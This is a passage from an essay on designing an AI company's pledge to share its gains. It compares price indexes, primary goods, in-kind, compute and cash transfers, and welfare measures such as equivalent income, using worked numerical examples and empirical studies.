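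This answers Arneson, but the ranking depends on the reference bundle. If the bundle contains five automated units for each scarce one, the carpenter has the equivalent of 24 copies and the student 20, so the student is now worse off. Fleurbaey mentions an equal share of all available resources as one possible standard. A pledge would have to specify its reference bundle before anyone knew which choice would be cheapest for the company.

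### Partial rankings

A drafter could also accept an incomplete ranking. The economist Amartya Sen suggested an "intersection approach", which ranks one person above another only if every reasonable set of weights gives that result. Gibbard proposed something similar in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979), replacing the index with a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities.

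The intersection approach leaves out the hard comparisons, but it can still conflict with people's preferences. Brun and Tungodden (2004), in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice*, show that it is incompatible with the Pareto principle unless people have identical preferences. The carpenter and the student illustrate the problem, since having more of both goods ranks as better under any positive weights.

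A pledge also needs a way to decide the cases that a partial ranking leaves open. When σ is 0.5, AI changes the household's purchases from 50 units of each good to 41 units of the scarce good and 183 of the automated one. Because the household has less of one good and more of the other, dominance can't settle whether it has gained. A company and a tenants' association could both accept the ranking and still disagree about whether the household is better off.

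Narrowing the range of weights can help. If both sides agree that a scarce unit counts for between one and ten automated units, the household comes out ahead after the change at any weight in that range, because it would fall behind only if a scarce unit counted for more than about 14.5 automated units. But the two sides would have to negotiate the range, and each would know which limits favoured it.

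### Points and minimum levels

A badly designed index could let a company meet its pledge for a small fraction of the original cost. Suppose the company promises each household 40 units of scarce goods and 20 of automated goods. The bundle costs 60 at the old prices. At the new prices it costs 82, of which 80 is for scarce goods and 2 is for automated ones.

If the company instead promises 60 points and counts every unit as one point, it can deliver 60 automated units for 6. This technically fulfills the promise, but the household gets plenty of tutoring and legal advice and no living space.

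Better weights would be of limited help. If a scarce unit counts for five points, the original bundle is worth 220 points, and the company can match that by delivering 220 automated units for 22. It would save money by delivering only automated goods unless a scarce unit counted for at least twenty points, because a scarce unit now costs twenty times as much as an automated one. The drafter would have had to predict that relative price when the company signed. Any weighted sum also lets the company replace any amount of one good with enough of another, even when the household needs both.

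Minimum levels prevent this. If the company must deliver 60 points including at least m scarce units, the cheapest way to do so costs

$$2m + 0.1(60 - m) = 6 + 1.9m$$

for any m up to 60. Each extra scarce unit in the minimum adds 1.90 to the cost.

| What the pledge requires | Cost at the new prices |
|---|---|
| 60 points, with no minimum | 6 |
| 60 points, including at least 20 scarce units | 44 |
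| 60 points, including at least 30 scarce units | 63 |
| At least 40 scarce and 20 automated units | 82 |
| Any bundle the household likes as much as 40 and 20, σ = 0.5 | 40 |
| The same, σ = 1 | 25 |
| The same, σ = 2 | 11 |

The last three rows show the other side of Arneson's dilemma. If the weights follow the household's preferences, the company has to estimate σ, as it would with a cost-of-living index. Minimums avoid that estimate, but they can cost far more than the household needs to stay as well off by its own standards.

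They also leave the company exposed to increases in the price of scarce goods. If that price rose to 4, the full bundle would cost 162. A company with 60 to spend couldn't meet the minimums even at today's prices. It could provide 30 scarce units and no automated ones, or 29 scarce units and all 20 automated ones. The second choice looks clearly better, but in closer cases the pledge would have to include weights or an order of priority, which would bring back the index problem.

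The company can use the minimums to calculate the sum and then pay 82 in cash instead of delivering the goods. With σ at 0.5, the household would buy about 34 scarce units and 150 automated ones. By its own standards, it would be about twice as well off as with the original bundle.

### Goods without prices

Money can't buy everything on Rawls's list of primary goods, but a points index can allow the things it can't buy to be traded for things it can. Suppose the index gives ten points to a vote on how a fund spends its money. A company could take away the vote and provide ten points' worth of automated services instead, at little cost, without lowering the total score. AI makes such trades more tempting because it lowers the price of the replacement while the value of the vote stays the same.

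The natural minimum for political power is a rule about who decides. A pledge could give recipients elected seats on the fund's governing body, access to its accounts and a right to appeal against its decisions. These rights would cost little, but the company would have to give up some control. If Anthropic's fund grew tenfold while the company's board kept control of it, recipients might have much more income but no more power. Rawls's list would cover both income and power, whereas a measure of purchasing power would cover only income.

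Opportunity is harder to measure, because equal chances can become worse for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people have an equal chance at 100 management jobs, and AI then eliminates 90 of the jobs. Each person's chance falls from 10% to 1%. Opportunity is still equal, and a large dividend might leave all the applicants richer. But they would have lost some of the varied opportunities and powers of responsible positions that Rawls also counts as primary goods.

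Rawls considers a related case in which a society excludes some people from positions, even though they benefit from other people's work. He thinks they could still justly complain, because they would miss the self-realisation that comes from carrying out social duties with skill. His case involves exclusion by other people, and it isn't clear that anyone has a right to a job a machine does better. But his argument does show why a cheque might not make up for losing a job.

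The social bases of self-respect depend partly on the terms of the payment. A household with a legal right to $200 a month can plan around it and sue if the company stops paying, while one that receives the same amount at the company's discretion has to hope that the company stays generous. A binding pledge would secure the social bases of self-respect as well as the money, unlike the revocable pledges made by Anthropic's founders.

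No company can provide all five primary goods on Rawls's list. It can share control of its own fund, but it can't guarantee free elections or fair access to schools. A government that pledges to share AI gains can reasonably promise minimums for all five, while a company can promise income, the powers it controls and a fair process for using them.

### People who need more to do the same things

Sen objected that primary goods are the wrong thing to measure, because people differ in what they can do with them. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have the same income as a neighbour and still be unable to get around town. Sen proposed measuring capabilities, what people are able to do and be. AI services raise the same problem, because a hundred hours of automated tutoring are worth little to a blind student if the software works only on a screen.

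Rawls partly conceded the point. In the essay for Sen and Williams, he set aside special medical needs but allowed that dealing with them might require Sen's capabilities as well as primary goods. In a fuller reply, he later argued that the list already reflects certain basic capabilities, because it consists of what people need to take part in society as free and equal citizens. He added that it can also cover illness and accidents, since it measures what people can expect over a lifetime. Two people can have the same health insurance, and so the same expectations, even if only one ever needs an expensive operation. Rawls still left the most severe disabilities for later work.

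The philosopher Thomas Pogge defended a resource-based standard more firmly. He argued that institutions can take account of human differences without measuring each person's capabilities. If a city builds stations that wheelchair users can't enter, for example, it gives them less of a public resource. Pogge also worried that a capability standard would require officials to label some people naturally inferior in order to compensate them.

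Pogge's reply works well for tutoring software, which a company can make accessible to everyone, but less well for private costs that remain after institutions have done what they should. But Sen's alternative also has an index problem, because someone has to weigh mobility against literacy or health.

It may be practical for a pledge to set different minimums for different needs. Suppose a wheelchair user needs 50 scarce units instead of 40, because wider doorways and room to turn take up space. The extra space cost 10 at the old prices and costs 20 now, so AI has doubled the added cost of the disability. If one recipient in twenty has this need, meeting it raises the company's average cost per person from 82 to 83.

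## Promising goods, services or computing instead of money

A pledge that guarantees each household 40 units of scarce goods already promises goods rather than money. Governments often make similar promises, such as free schooling, subsidised rice or public housing. The main difference from a cash payment is who loses when prices change. If rents rise, a company that promised each tenant a flat has to cover the increase, while one that pays $200 a month leaves it to the tenants.

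### Services, capital and computing

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing wealth once machines can do most work. A universal basic income would give everyone cash. Universal basic services would give everyone free public services like those in Norway or Sweden, plus food and housing. Under universal basic capital, the government would give people shares or other assets, perhaps with limits on selling them, and people would live on the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns the assets and decides how to use the returns. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's helps finance public services.

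Trammell and Ho think the main difference between a basic income, a state wealth fund and individual shares is how much control people would have over the companies and machines that produce their income. People on a basic income can vote for politicians who tax companies. A state with a wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and people with their own shares can vote directly. At the extreme, they consider giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, much as workers can go on strike today. This would address the common worry that governments and companies will stop supporting people whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho don't think this is inevitable, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who don't work.

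Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, argue for giving people assets because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of the country's shares, which a basic income wouldn't change. Their best example is Australia, where compulsory contributions have built up nearly $4.2 trillion in retirement savings since 1992. But those contributions come from employment, which AI could reduce, and Berggruen and Gardels accept that a fund for everyone would need another source of money.

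Small accounts also take a long time to matter. A 2025 US law puts $1,000 into an investment account for young children and blocks withdrawals until they turn 18. If an account opened at birth grew 5% a year faster than prices, it would hold about $2,400 by then. A payout of 4% a year would come to less than $100.

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute" on a podcast in May 2024. Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024), everyone would get a share of the compute behind GPT-7, a hypothetical future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Altman sounds tentative in the longer quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, where he says that money might solve some problems but not all, and wonders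 whether compute might work better than a traditional basic income.

### Why not just give people cash?

People with enough cash could buy shares, services or computing for themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might still choose for them: biases, effects on other people and economies of scale.

People might save too little of a basic income or invest it badly, partly because they are used to living on wages. This is a better argument for giving people capital than for giving them food or housing, because a family that spends its rent money on something else will have trouble with its landlord within weeks, but might take thirty years to regret selling its shares.

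Selling a share can also affect other people. If most people sold their shares to a few rich buyers, those buyers might gain enough political power to harm everyone else, including people who kept their shares. No single seller would have much reason to consider this risk.

Economies of scale can let a large organisation provide something more cheaply than individuals can buy it. Trammell and Ho mention public transport, and suggest that a national fund might be able to invest in private companies that small savers can't. An AI company has a similar advantage with its own services, since it can often serve another user at little extra cost.

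Protection against price changes isn't on Trammell and Ho's list, but it may be the best reason to promise goods in the example economy.

### Who bears the price risk

Suppose a company promises each household something worth 10 before AI changes prices. Automated goods then fall in price from 1 to 0.1, and scarce goods rise from 1 to 2.

| Promise | Cost to the company after AI | What the household can get |
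|---|---|---|
| A payment of 10 | 10 | 5 scarce units or 100 automated units |
| 10 scarce units | 20 | 10 scarce units |
| 10 automated units | 1 | 10 automated units |

If a company promises a household a fixed sum of money, the household bears the risk that prices change. It loses if it needs something whose price rises, such as living space, and gains if it wants something whose price falls, such as tutoring. The company bears that risk if it promises a fixed quantity of a good instead. This gives an AI company a good reason to promise automated goods, which it expects to get cheaper.

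A promise of scarce goods protects tenants better, but an AI company might be unable to keep it. If everyone spends like the household with σ at 0.5, sales of automated goods fall from 50 per household to 18. Providing 10 scarce units to every household would then cost 20 per household, more than the whole AI industry's revenue. The company could reduce this risk by buying buildings or long leases when it makes the promise, because they would become more valuable as rents rose.

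A government that promises basic services can also respond to rising costs by cutting quality. If the law guarantees "decent housing" and rents double, officials can offer smaller flats or let the waiting list grow. The promise protects people from higher prices only if it specifies standards such as floor space, location and maximum waiting time.

### Food rations in India

India's Public Distribution System sells rice and other staples to eligible households at far below market prices. Because the ration price is low, the benefit rises automatically when rice becomes more expensive in local shops. Gadenne, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *In-Kind Transfers as Insurance*, work out when this makes a ration better than a fixed cash payment with the same average value. For a free ration of z kilograms, the extra benefit to the household is

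$$W_{\text{ration}} - W_{\text{cash}} = z\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_y,\,p)$$

where p is the market price and v_y is the marginal utility of income, the amount that an extra rupee adds to the household's welfare. The ration is better if extra money tends to matter more when rice is expensive.

That isn't always so. A higher price makes the household poorer, so an extra rupee matters more, but the rupee also buys less rice. In Gadenne and colleagues' model, the first effect is larger when this expression is positive:

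$$\alpha(\gamma - \eta) - \gamma\varepsilon$$

Here α is the share of income that the household spends on the good, and η is the percentage by which its purchases of the good rise when its income rises by 1%. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as the household gets richer, and ε is the percentage change in the household's income when the price rises by 1%.

The same expression can be used to find who in the example economy would prefer a promise of housing to a fixed payment. There, η is 1, and α is 0.5 because a household spends half its income on scarce goods at the old prices. Suppose γ is 2. For a tenant whose income doesn't change with rents, the expression equals 0.5, so the tenant would prefer housing. If AI reduces a bookkeeper's income by 0.2% for each 1% rise in rents, the expression equals 0.9, and the bookkeeper has a stronger reason to prefer housing.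 For a landlord whose income rises by 0.5% with each 1% rise in rents, it equals −0.5, so the landlord would prefer the fixed payment.

To test the idea, Gadenne and colleagues used surveys of 524,911 households in 28 Indian states between 2003 and 2012. They treated a calorie shortage as a sign that extra money would matter a lot. When rice cost 10% more, the share of households with enough calories was 1.3 percentage points lower. The whole effect came from the poorer half of households.

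They then compared households as states changed ration prices and eligibility. A subsidy worth 100 rupees, about the average for households that received one, raised the share of households with enough calories by 10.7 percentage points. It also reduced the effect of rice prices on calories by 68%. States didn't make these changes at random, so other events could have influenced the results, but calorie trends were flat before eligibility expanded.

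This is good evidence that a fixed quantity of food can protect poor people from price rises. It is weaker evidence for housing because rice, unlike housing, is easy to move. The Indian government buys most of its rice in a few states and sends it across the country, so a bad harvest in one district need not raise the government's costs much. If AI raised rents in every city, a company that had promised housing would face higher costs for all its recipients at once.

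In Gadenne and colleagues' model, cash that varies with prices is better than a ration. They see rations as a practical alternative where nobody collects good local price data. Many rich cities have such data for rents, so a company there could link its cash payments to local rents instead of providing housing itself.

### Food boxes and cash in Mexico

A promise of goods can also change prices for people who receive nothing. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) studied a Mexican programme that randomly divided 208 poor villages into three groups. Half received monthly boxes of food such as rice, beans and cooking oil, which the government brought in by truck. A quarter received 150 pesos a month for each eligible household, and the rest received nothing. About 89% of households in the food and cash villages were eligible, and 194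 villages had usable data.

One to two years later, shops in villages with food boxes charged 3.7% less for the same foods than shops in villages with no programme. In the cash villages, prices were 0.2% higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The effects were larger in poorer, more remote villages, which have fewer shops. In those villages, food boxes lowered prices by 5% relative to cash, and cash raised food prices in general by about 1.5%. Cunha and colleagues warn that their estimates of the total gain to consumers are imprecise.

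The boxes contained food worth 206 pesos in local shops, but recipients valued them at only about 146 pesos, or 71% of that price. Cunha and colleagues reach this estimate by counting the 116 pesos' worth that recipients would have bought anyway at full price, and assuming that the other 90 pesos' worth, which households ate in addition or resold, was worth a third of its price to them.

Food boxes were less wasteful than that suggests, because the government had bought the food wholesale for about 150 pesos. Delivery added 30 pesos for a box and 20 for a cash payment. Each peso the government spent therefore gave recipients about 81 cents of value with boxes and 88 cents with cash. In the less developed villages, consumers also gained from lower prices, by about 14% of the value of the transfer. That would be enough to make boxes better than cash for them per peso spent, although some of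 the gain came from shopkeepers.

Prices fell in Mexico because the trucks brought in extra food. If a company rents existing flats and gives them to its recipients, it does not add to the supply of housing and could push up rents as much as cash would. If it builds new flats where there is land for them, rents could fall for other tenants as well.

### What a promise of computing is worth

Computing raises the opposite problem, because a fixed quantity can become very cheap for the company to provide. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given amount of AI work falls 13-fold each year. At that rate, AI tutoring that costs a company $100 a month at the start would cost 1/169 as much, or 59 cents a month, two years later.

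The lessons may be just as useful to a student as before. But by then, the student's family could buy them for about 59 cents if the seller charged only what they cost to provide, so the pledge would add almost nothing to what the family could afford. Some services could also become less useful. A tenant with a two-year-old AI legal assistant might do badly in a dispute with a landlord who has the latest one.

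Altman's "slice" of compute could mean several quite different promises. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of running chips falls by an eighth every six months, while better software multiplies the work each chip does by ten every year. The price of chip time then falls about 1.3-fold a year, and the two changes together give the 13-fold fall.

| Monthly promise, worth $100 at the start | Cost after two years | Amount of AI work, compared with the start |
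|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of work at the original standard | $0.59 | The same |
| A fixed amount of chip time | $59 | 100 times as much |
| $100 to spend on AI | $100 | 169 times as much |
| A fixed share of all computing, if total spending on it doubles | $200 | 338 times as much |

A company that promised only "access to our AI" could choose the first row and pay very little. A pledge could avoid this by specifying the best model the company sells at any given time, which would also require the company to keep paying for improvements.

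The value of a fixed share of automated goods depends on how much everyone else spends on them. In the example economy, 20% of all automated goods is worth 10 per household before AI. If everyone spends like the example household, after prices change it is worth 3.7 with σ at 0.5, 10 with σ at 1 and 19 with σ at 2. Recipients get more automated goods in all three cases. But if they sell their share to pay for housing, they can buy 1.8, 5 or 9.5 scarce units, down from 10 before AI. A share of computing therefore protects people from being left behind in the market for AI, but not from higher rents.

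No single company could promise a share of all computing, because its rivals own much of it. It could promise a share of its own computing, but that share would lose value if customers moved to a rival. Recipients who wanted money would also have to find a buyer for their share. If most of them sold at once, the price could fall just when they needed the income.

The company also needs to say how it values what it gives. If a service sells for $100 but costs $20 to provide, the company could claim to have given five times what it spent. This matters for the 2020 windfall clause because O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company count gifts of its own AI towards what it owes to one of their proposed funds, but only if the teams using the AI had asked for it. This condition is meant to stop the company from meeting its obligation with services nobody wanted.

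### How good is cash?

Cash avoids many of these problems because recipients can spend it on whatever has become expensive or useful. Poor recipients show little sign of wasting it. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) reports no credible evidence that cash from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor African households about $1,000 each, increases spending on alcohol or cigarettes. Yet Gadenne and colleagues cite surveys in India, Kenya, Ecuador and elsewhere in which recipients often preferred food to cash, and many gave unstable prices as a reason.

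O'Keefe and colleagues had three reasons for not relying on cash alone. One was that a universal payment isn't aimed at the people AI harms, so a displaced bookkeeper gets no more than a landlord. The same is true of universal services, capital or compute. They also thought that people given cash would spend too little on things a whole community shares. For example, no household would build a footbridge with its own $1,000, even if the whole village needed one. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2025) describes a $1.2 million trial in Uganda that combines cash with footbridges.

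Their other reason was that some health programmes did more good per dollar than cash, according to GiveWell. They still do, but the gap has narrowed. In 2024, GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's main programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. Part of the increase came from people who received no cash but benefited when their neighbours spent more. In GiveWell's calculation for Rwanda, about half of the total benefit comes from recipients' higher spending and a third from these effects on neighbours. The rest includes fewer deaths among young children.

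GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark based on the direct benefit of giving cash to very poor people. Since May 2026, it has funded programmes that it expects to do at least six times as much good per dollar as that benchmark. It puts GiveDirectly's programme at three to four times the benchmark, or between half and two thirds of the level GiveWell requires. In 2024, the programme was 30% to 40% as cost-effective as the last grants GiveWell was making.

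Cash might be better still. A study in Kenya found much larger benefits to neighbours than GiveWell assumes, and GiveWell calculates that accepting that finding in full would raise its estimate to between four and six times. GiveDirectly reports early results showing that recipients still spent about 12% more than similar households up to seven years later. GiveWell gives those results little weight until other researchers have examined them, and it calls all its cost-effectiveness figures extremely rough. The figures also concern people living on a few dollars a day, so they are little help in judging whether a displaced bookkeeper in a rich city needs cash or housing.

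The size of a pledge could matter more than any of these corrections. GiveWell says it can lower its requirement when it has more money, because it can then fund good programmes it would otherwise have to turn down. A windfall fund with $488 billion to spend in a year could pay for the best health programmes with most of its money left over, and the next best programmes might do no more good than cash.

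## Welfare: utility, life satisfaction and comparison between people

GiveWell can rank health programmes against cash only because it has a way to compare how much each improves people's lives. A pledge stated in terms of welfare would make that comparison part of the promise, because the company would owe whatever it takes to improve recipients' lives by some amount or bring them up to some standard.

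Welfare can mean either good experiences or satisfied preferences, and a person can have one without the other. The philosopher G. A. Cohen explains in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) that a preference is satisfied when the world is the way the person wants it to be, whether or not they know it. Suppose a father wants his daughter, who works abroad, to be safe. If she is, his preference is satisfied, even if he hasn't heard from her for a week and can't sleep.

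A drafter has to choose which measure of welfare to use because not everyone puts enjoyment first. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) describes two scholars who both value creative work, one of whom would give up more social pleasure for it than the other. A fund that equalized their enjoyment could leave them unequal in something they care about more.

### When a price index already measures welfare

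If welfare means satisfied preferences, a true cost-of-living index is enough to track it for one person whose preferences stay the same, because income divided by that index rises exactly when the person moves to a situation they prefer. With σ at 1, a company that promised to keep the example household's welfare at its old level would owe 44.7, the same sum as under the index.

A welfare metric gives different results when the company has to compare people who want different things, or when AI changes something that has no price, such as a person's health or the work they do.

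### Equivalent income

Equivalent income is the income that, at chosen reference prices, would leave a person as well off as they are now. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, extends the idea beyond prices and defines it as the income M that solves

$$u_i(M, z_0) = u_i(m_i, z_i)$$

Here m_i is the person's actual income, and z_i is everything else that matters to them, such as prices, health and working conditions. The reference values of those things, z₀, are the same for everyone. As with the reference bundle, u_i only has to rank situations in the order the person would. If only prices differ, M is the expenditure function at the reference prices.

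Suppose Rosa spends 80% of her money on scarce goods and Tom spends 20%, and both have a σ of 1. After the price change, each has an income of 100. Rosa's cost of living has risen by about 10%, while Tom's has fallen by 82%.

| Reference prices (automated, scarce) | Rosa's equivalent income | Tom's equivalent income | Rosa's share of 200 if the two are to be equally well off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (1, 1) | 91 | 549 | 172 |
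| In between (0.32, 1.41) | 95 | 234 | 142 |
| New (0.1, 2) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column shows how the choice of reference prices affects Rosa's share. If a fund had 200 to divide between them and aimed to make them equally well off, it would give Rosa 172 at the old reference prices and 100 at the new ones.

Critics have called this choice arbitrary. Fleurbaey replies that we can give ethical reasons for it. A good reference is a set of conditions in which we would be content to compare people by income alone. Reference prices would usually be close to actual prices, or near the middle of the range if actual prices vary widely. But Fleurbaey would make an exception if the market unfairly favoured one way of life. If meat were a cheaper source of protein than vegetables, for example, we might choose reference prices that made the two diets equally expensive.

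The same reasoning applies to Rosa. Someone who thinks AI has unfairly made her way of life expensive would choose reference prices near the old ones, while someone who thinks nobody has a claim to cheap land would choose the new ones. Neither side can use a separate reference for each person. *Interpersonal Comparisons by Means of Money Metric Utilities* shows that doing so breaks several accepted conditions for fair comparison.

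### Why adding up equivalent incomes is risky

The sum of everyone's equivalent income can rise when a transfer makes two equally well-off people unequal, as the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1988. A company that promised to raise this sum could therefore keep its promise through such a transfer.

Fleurbaey gives an example that can be restated with scarce and automated goods, each with a reference price of 1. Two neighbours have the same preferences, and each has 10 units of each good. Automated goods are no use to them until they have more than 10 scarce units, and after that each extra scarce unit is useful only with an automated one. Each neighbour's equivalent income is 10, because 10 scarce units alone would leave them just as well off.

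If one scarce unit moves from the first neighbour to the second, the first neighbour's equivalent income falls to 9. The second can now use 11 scarce units and 1 automated one, so their equivalent income rises to 12. The total rises from 20 to 21, so a company that had promised to raise it would have to approve the transfer.

Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that this way of measuring social welfare is flawed. Fleurbaey instead takes the example as an argument for giving absolute priority to the worst off, because a rule that did so would reject the transfer. That rule is close to Rawls's difference principle.

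Bosmans, Decancq and Ooghe (2018), in *Who's afraid of aggregating money metrics?*, question both sides' assumption that moving goods from a richer person to a poorer one is always an improvement. Moving the scarce unit back would make the neighbours equal again, but it would also leave one more automated unit unused. Bosmans and colleagues require a ranking to count as improvements only transfers that cause no such waste. They prove that, given a few other basic conditions, the ranking must be based on equivalent incomes, though how much priority it gives the worst off can vary.

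*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues, more sceptically, that equivalent incomes may not be amounts of any common unit, even at the same reference prices, in which case adding them makes no sense. Those making a pledge can avoid most of this dispute if they use equivalent incomes only to identify the worst off and pay them first.

Adding up what people would pay for a change, as cost-benefit analysts often do, can be even worse. Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) show in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that this method can approve a change and then approve its reversal. Suppose a manager has an income of 200 and poor health, while a gardener has an income of 50 and good health. Both think any income in good health is as good as twice that income in poor health.

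If the gardener and the manager swap places, the gardener could give up 100 of the new income and still be as well off as before. The manager would need 50 more to be as well off as before, so the total gain is 50. But swapping back also produces a gain of 50, so a company could report progress indefinitely by moving the same two people back and forth. Equivalent income avoids this because the reference stays fixed. With good health as the reference, the two equivalent incomes are 100 and 50 both before and after the swap.

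### A promised gain and a promised level

A company can promise to make people better off by a certain amount or promise them a certain standard of living. The two promises cost the same when the company signs, but can differ greatly once AI changes wages and prices.

To compare them, we need a measure of how much a given improvement is worth to people at different incomes. A common choice is log utility, in which welfare is the natural logarithm of income divided by the cost of living. Doubling any income then adds the same amount of welfare:

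$$\ln\frac{2m}{P} - \ln\frac{m}{P} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

where m is income and P is the cost-of-living index. The price index cancels out, so the cost of this gain depends only on the household's income.

The household that spends evenly on both goods, with σ at 1, has an income of 100 before AI. One company promises it the welfare gain from doubling an income. Another promises the standard of living that 200 would buy at the old prices. Each would have to pay 100 if nothing changed.

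Suppose AI then cuts the household's wages to 20 and changes prices as before. The first company now owes 20. The second owes 69.4, because the promised standard costs 89.4 at the new prices and the household has 20 of its own.

| Household's situation | Cost of the promised gain | Cost of the promised level |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, with wages of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After AI, with wages still at 100 | 100 | 0 |
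| After AI, with wages of 20 | 20 | 69.4 |

The promise of a gain helps the household least when it most needs help. With 40 to spend at the new prices, the household has the standard of living that 89.4 would have bought before AI. The company has kept its promise at a fifth of the original cost, but the household is worse off than it was before AI.

A promised level protects the household from this, but if wages stay at 100, cheap automated goods raise the household above that level without any help, and the company owes nothing however rich it has become. Below that level, the household also has little financial reason to work, because each extra dollar it earns reduces the payment by a dollar. A drafter could avoid the first problem by promising whichever of the two payments is larger, and could reduce the second by basing the payment on average local wages instead of the household's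 own.

### Who should pay for expensive tastes?

Measured by equivalent income at the old reference prices, Rosa is much worse off than Tom because she prefers scarce goods. Dworkin's best-known objection to welfare as a standard of equality is that other people would have to pay for such tastes. His example is Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for old claret and plovers' eggs and then needs more money than anyone else to be as satisfied as they are.

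Cohen agrees that Louis has no claim to extra money, but only because Louis chose to develop the taste. Other people don't choose theirs. Paul loves photography but can't afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. If Paul can't help loving photography, Cohen thinks an egalitarian should subsidise it. He adds that we should have more sympathy for someone who developed a taste before it became expensive, if they couldn't have foreseen the change.

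A tenant who settled in a city twenty years ago, like the translator who trained before AI could do the work, had no chance to plan for the new prices. By Cohen's test, the tenant has a stronger claim than someone who moves there after the change, knowing the rents. According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009), Cohen later gave up the view that no chosen disadvantage deserves compensation and made an exception for expensive tastes that people endorse by their own judgement of what is valuable.

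A company would still have to work out whether heavy spending on scarce goods reflects a taste or a need. Rosa might spend heavily on housing because she wants a flat on the best street, or because she has three children and a parent who uses a wheelchair. The company couldn't tell which from her spending at one date.

Suppose another household needs at least 60 units of the scarce good and divides the rest of its money evenly between the two goods. At the old prices, with an income of 100, it spends 60 on the minimum and 20 more on the scarce good, so like Rosa it spends 80% of its income on that good. At the new prices, the minimum alone costs 120, which is more than its income. It would need 137.9 to regain its old standard of living, while Rosa would need 109.9.

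Statisticians could tell Rosa apart from the household with the minimum by looking at how their spending changes as they get richer. If both incomes had doubled to 200 at the old prices, Rosa would still have spent 80% on scarce goods, while the other household would have spent only 65%. In practice, people tend to spend a smaller share on housing as their incomes rise, which suggests that much of the heavy spending by poor tenants reflects need.

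Even this evidence can't show whether a household could have avoided the need. A large family may be unable to manage in a small flat, but so may a collector with forty pianos. The company would have to judge for itself whether a need was avoidable, or adjust only for needs that an outsider can check, such as those due to disability or household size.

### Urgency and adaptation

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that the strength of a person's preference is the wrong measure of their claim on others. Suppose someone would go without a decent diet to build a monument to their god. Scanlon denies that their claim to help with the monument is as strong as a hungry person's claim to food, even if both kinds of help cost the same. Equivalent income cannot make this distinction. Rosa's equivalent income is 91 at the old reference prices whether she wants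 the land for her children's bedrooms or for a shrine.

Scanlon proposes instead an objective standard, which ranks some interests as more urgent than others regardless of what the individual prefers. He concedes that the reasons for using one seem inconclusive and possibly circular. The standard would also require the company to decide which interests are urgent, and a religious recipient might reasonably object to the company's list.

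Cohen thinks the monument builder may have a claim to help, because everyone should be equally able to worship. But the claim would lapse if the religion required a monument precisely because it was expensive. The same exception applies to the status goods discussed earlier. Someone who wants a flat on the best street because few people can afford it wouldn't want it to be cheap, so a pledge needn't make up for the price.

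Another objection, from Sen, is that badly off people often lower their expectations and report being as satisfied as everyone else. Suppose a manager's income falls from 300 to 150, while a cleaner's rises from 50 to 100. The manager may be disappointed and the cleaner delighted, although both would rather have the manager's life. A pledge based on satisfaction would then send money to the manager. Fleurbaey argues that equivalent income respects people's own judgement better in such cases, because it ranks the manager as better off, as they both do.

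Cohen makes a similar point about disability. Nobody would refuse a wheelchair to Tiny Tim, Dickens's disabled child, on the grounds that he was already happy. But Cohen also imagines a man who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. The man lacks no ability, yet he has a good claim to expensive painkillers. Cohen concludes that both resources and welfare matter, and admits that he can't say systematically what else matters or how to compare them.

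### What happens when people get more money

Surveys broadly support using log utility. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth asked people how they felt at moments during the day and found that happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 20% of people.

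Among the least happy people, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then levelled off, according to Knowledge at Wharton. It rose steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest it rose faster above $100,000. Overall, doubling income from $20,000 to $40,000 goes with about the same difference in happiness as doubling it from $100,000 to $200,000.

But these comparisons are between people with different incomes, who may also differ in health, education or temperament. Anyone designing a pledge needs to know what happens when someone receives extra money. The best evidence for rich countries comes from a large trial by OpenResearch, a nonprofit associated with OpenAI's Sam Altman.

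*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a trial that enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with an average household income of about $29,900. From November 2020, a randomly chosen 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment was worth about 40% of household income. 96% of participants answered the last main survey.

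In the first year, people who received $1,000 a month reported higher well-being than the comparison group on several measures. In the second and third years, the difference disappeared, although the payments continued. Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week and spent most of the extra time on leisure. They also spent more money, mainly on everyday goods and services.

This is a poor result for a pledge measured by enjoyment or life satisfaction. With log utility, a 40% increase in income should be worth about half as much as a doubling, and surveys of income and happiness suggest the difference should last. A company that had promised higher reported well-being would have kept its promise in the first year and broken it in the third, even though the monthly payment stayed the same.

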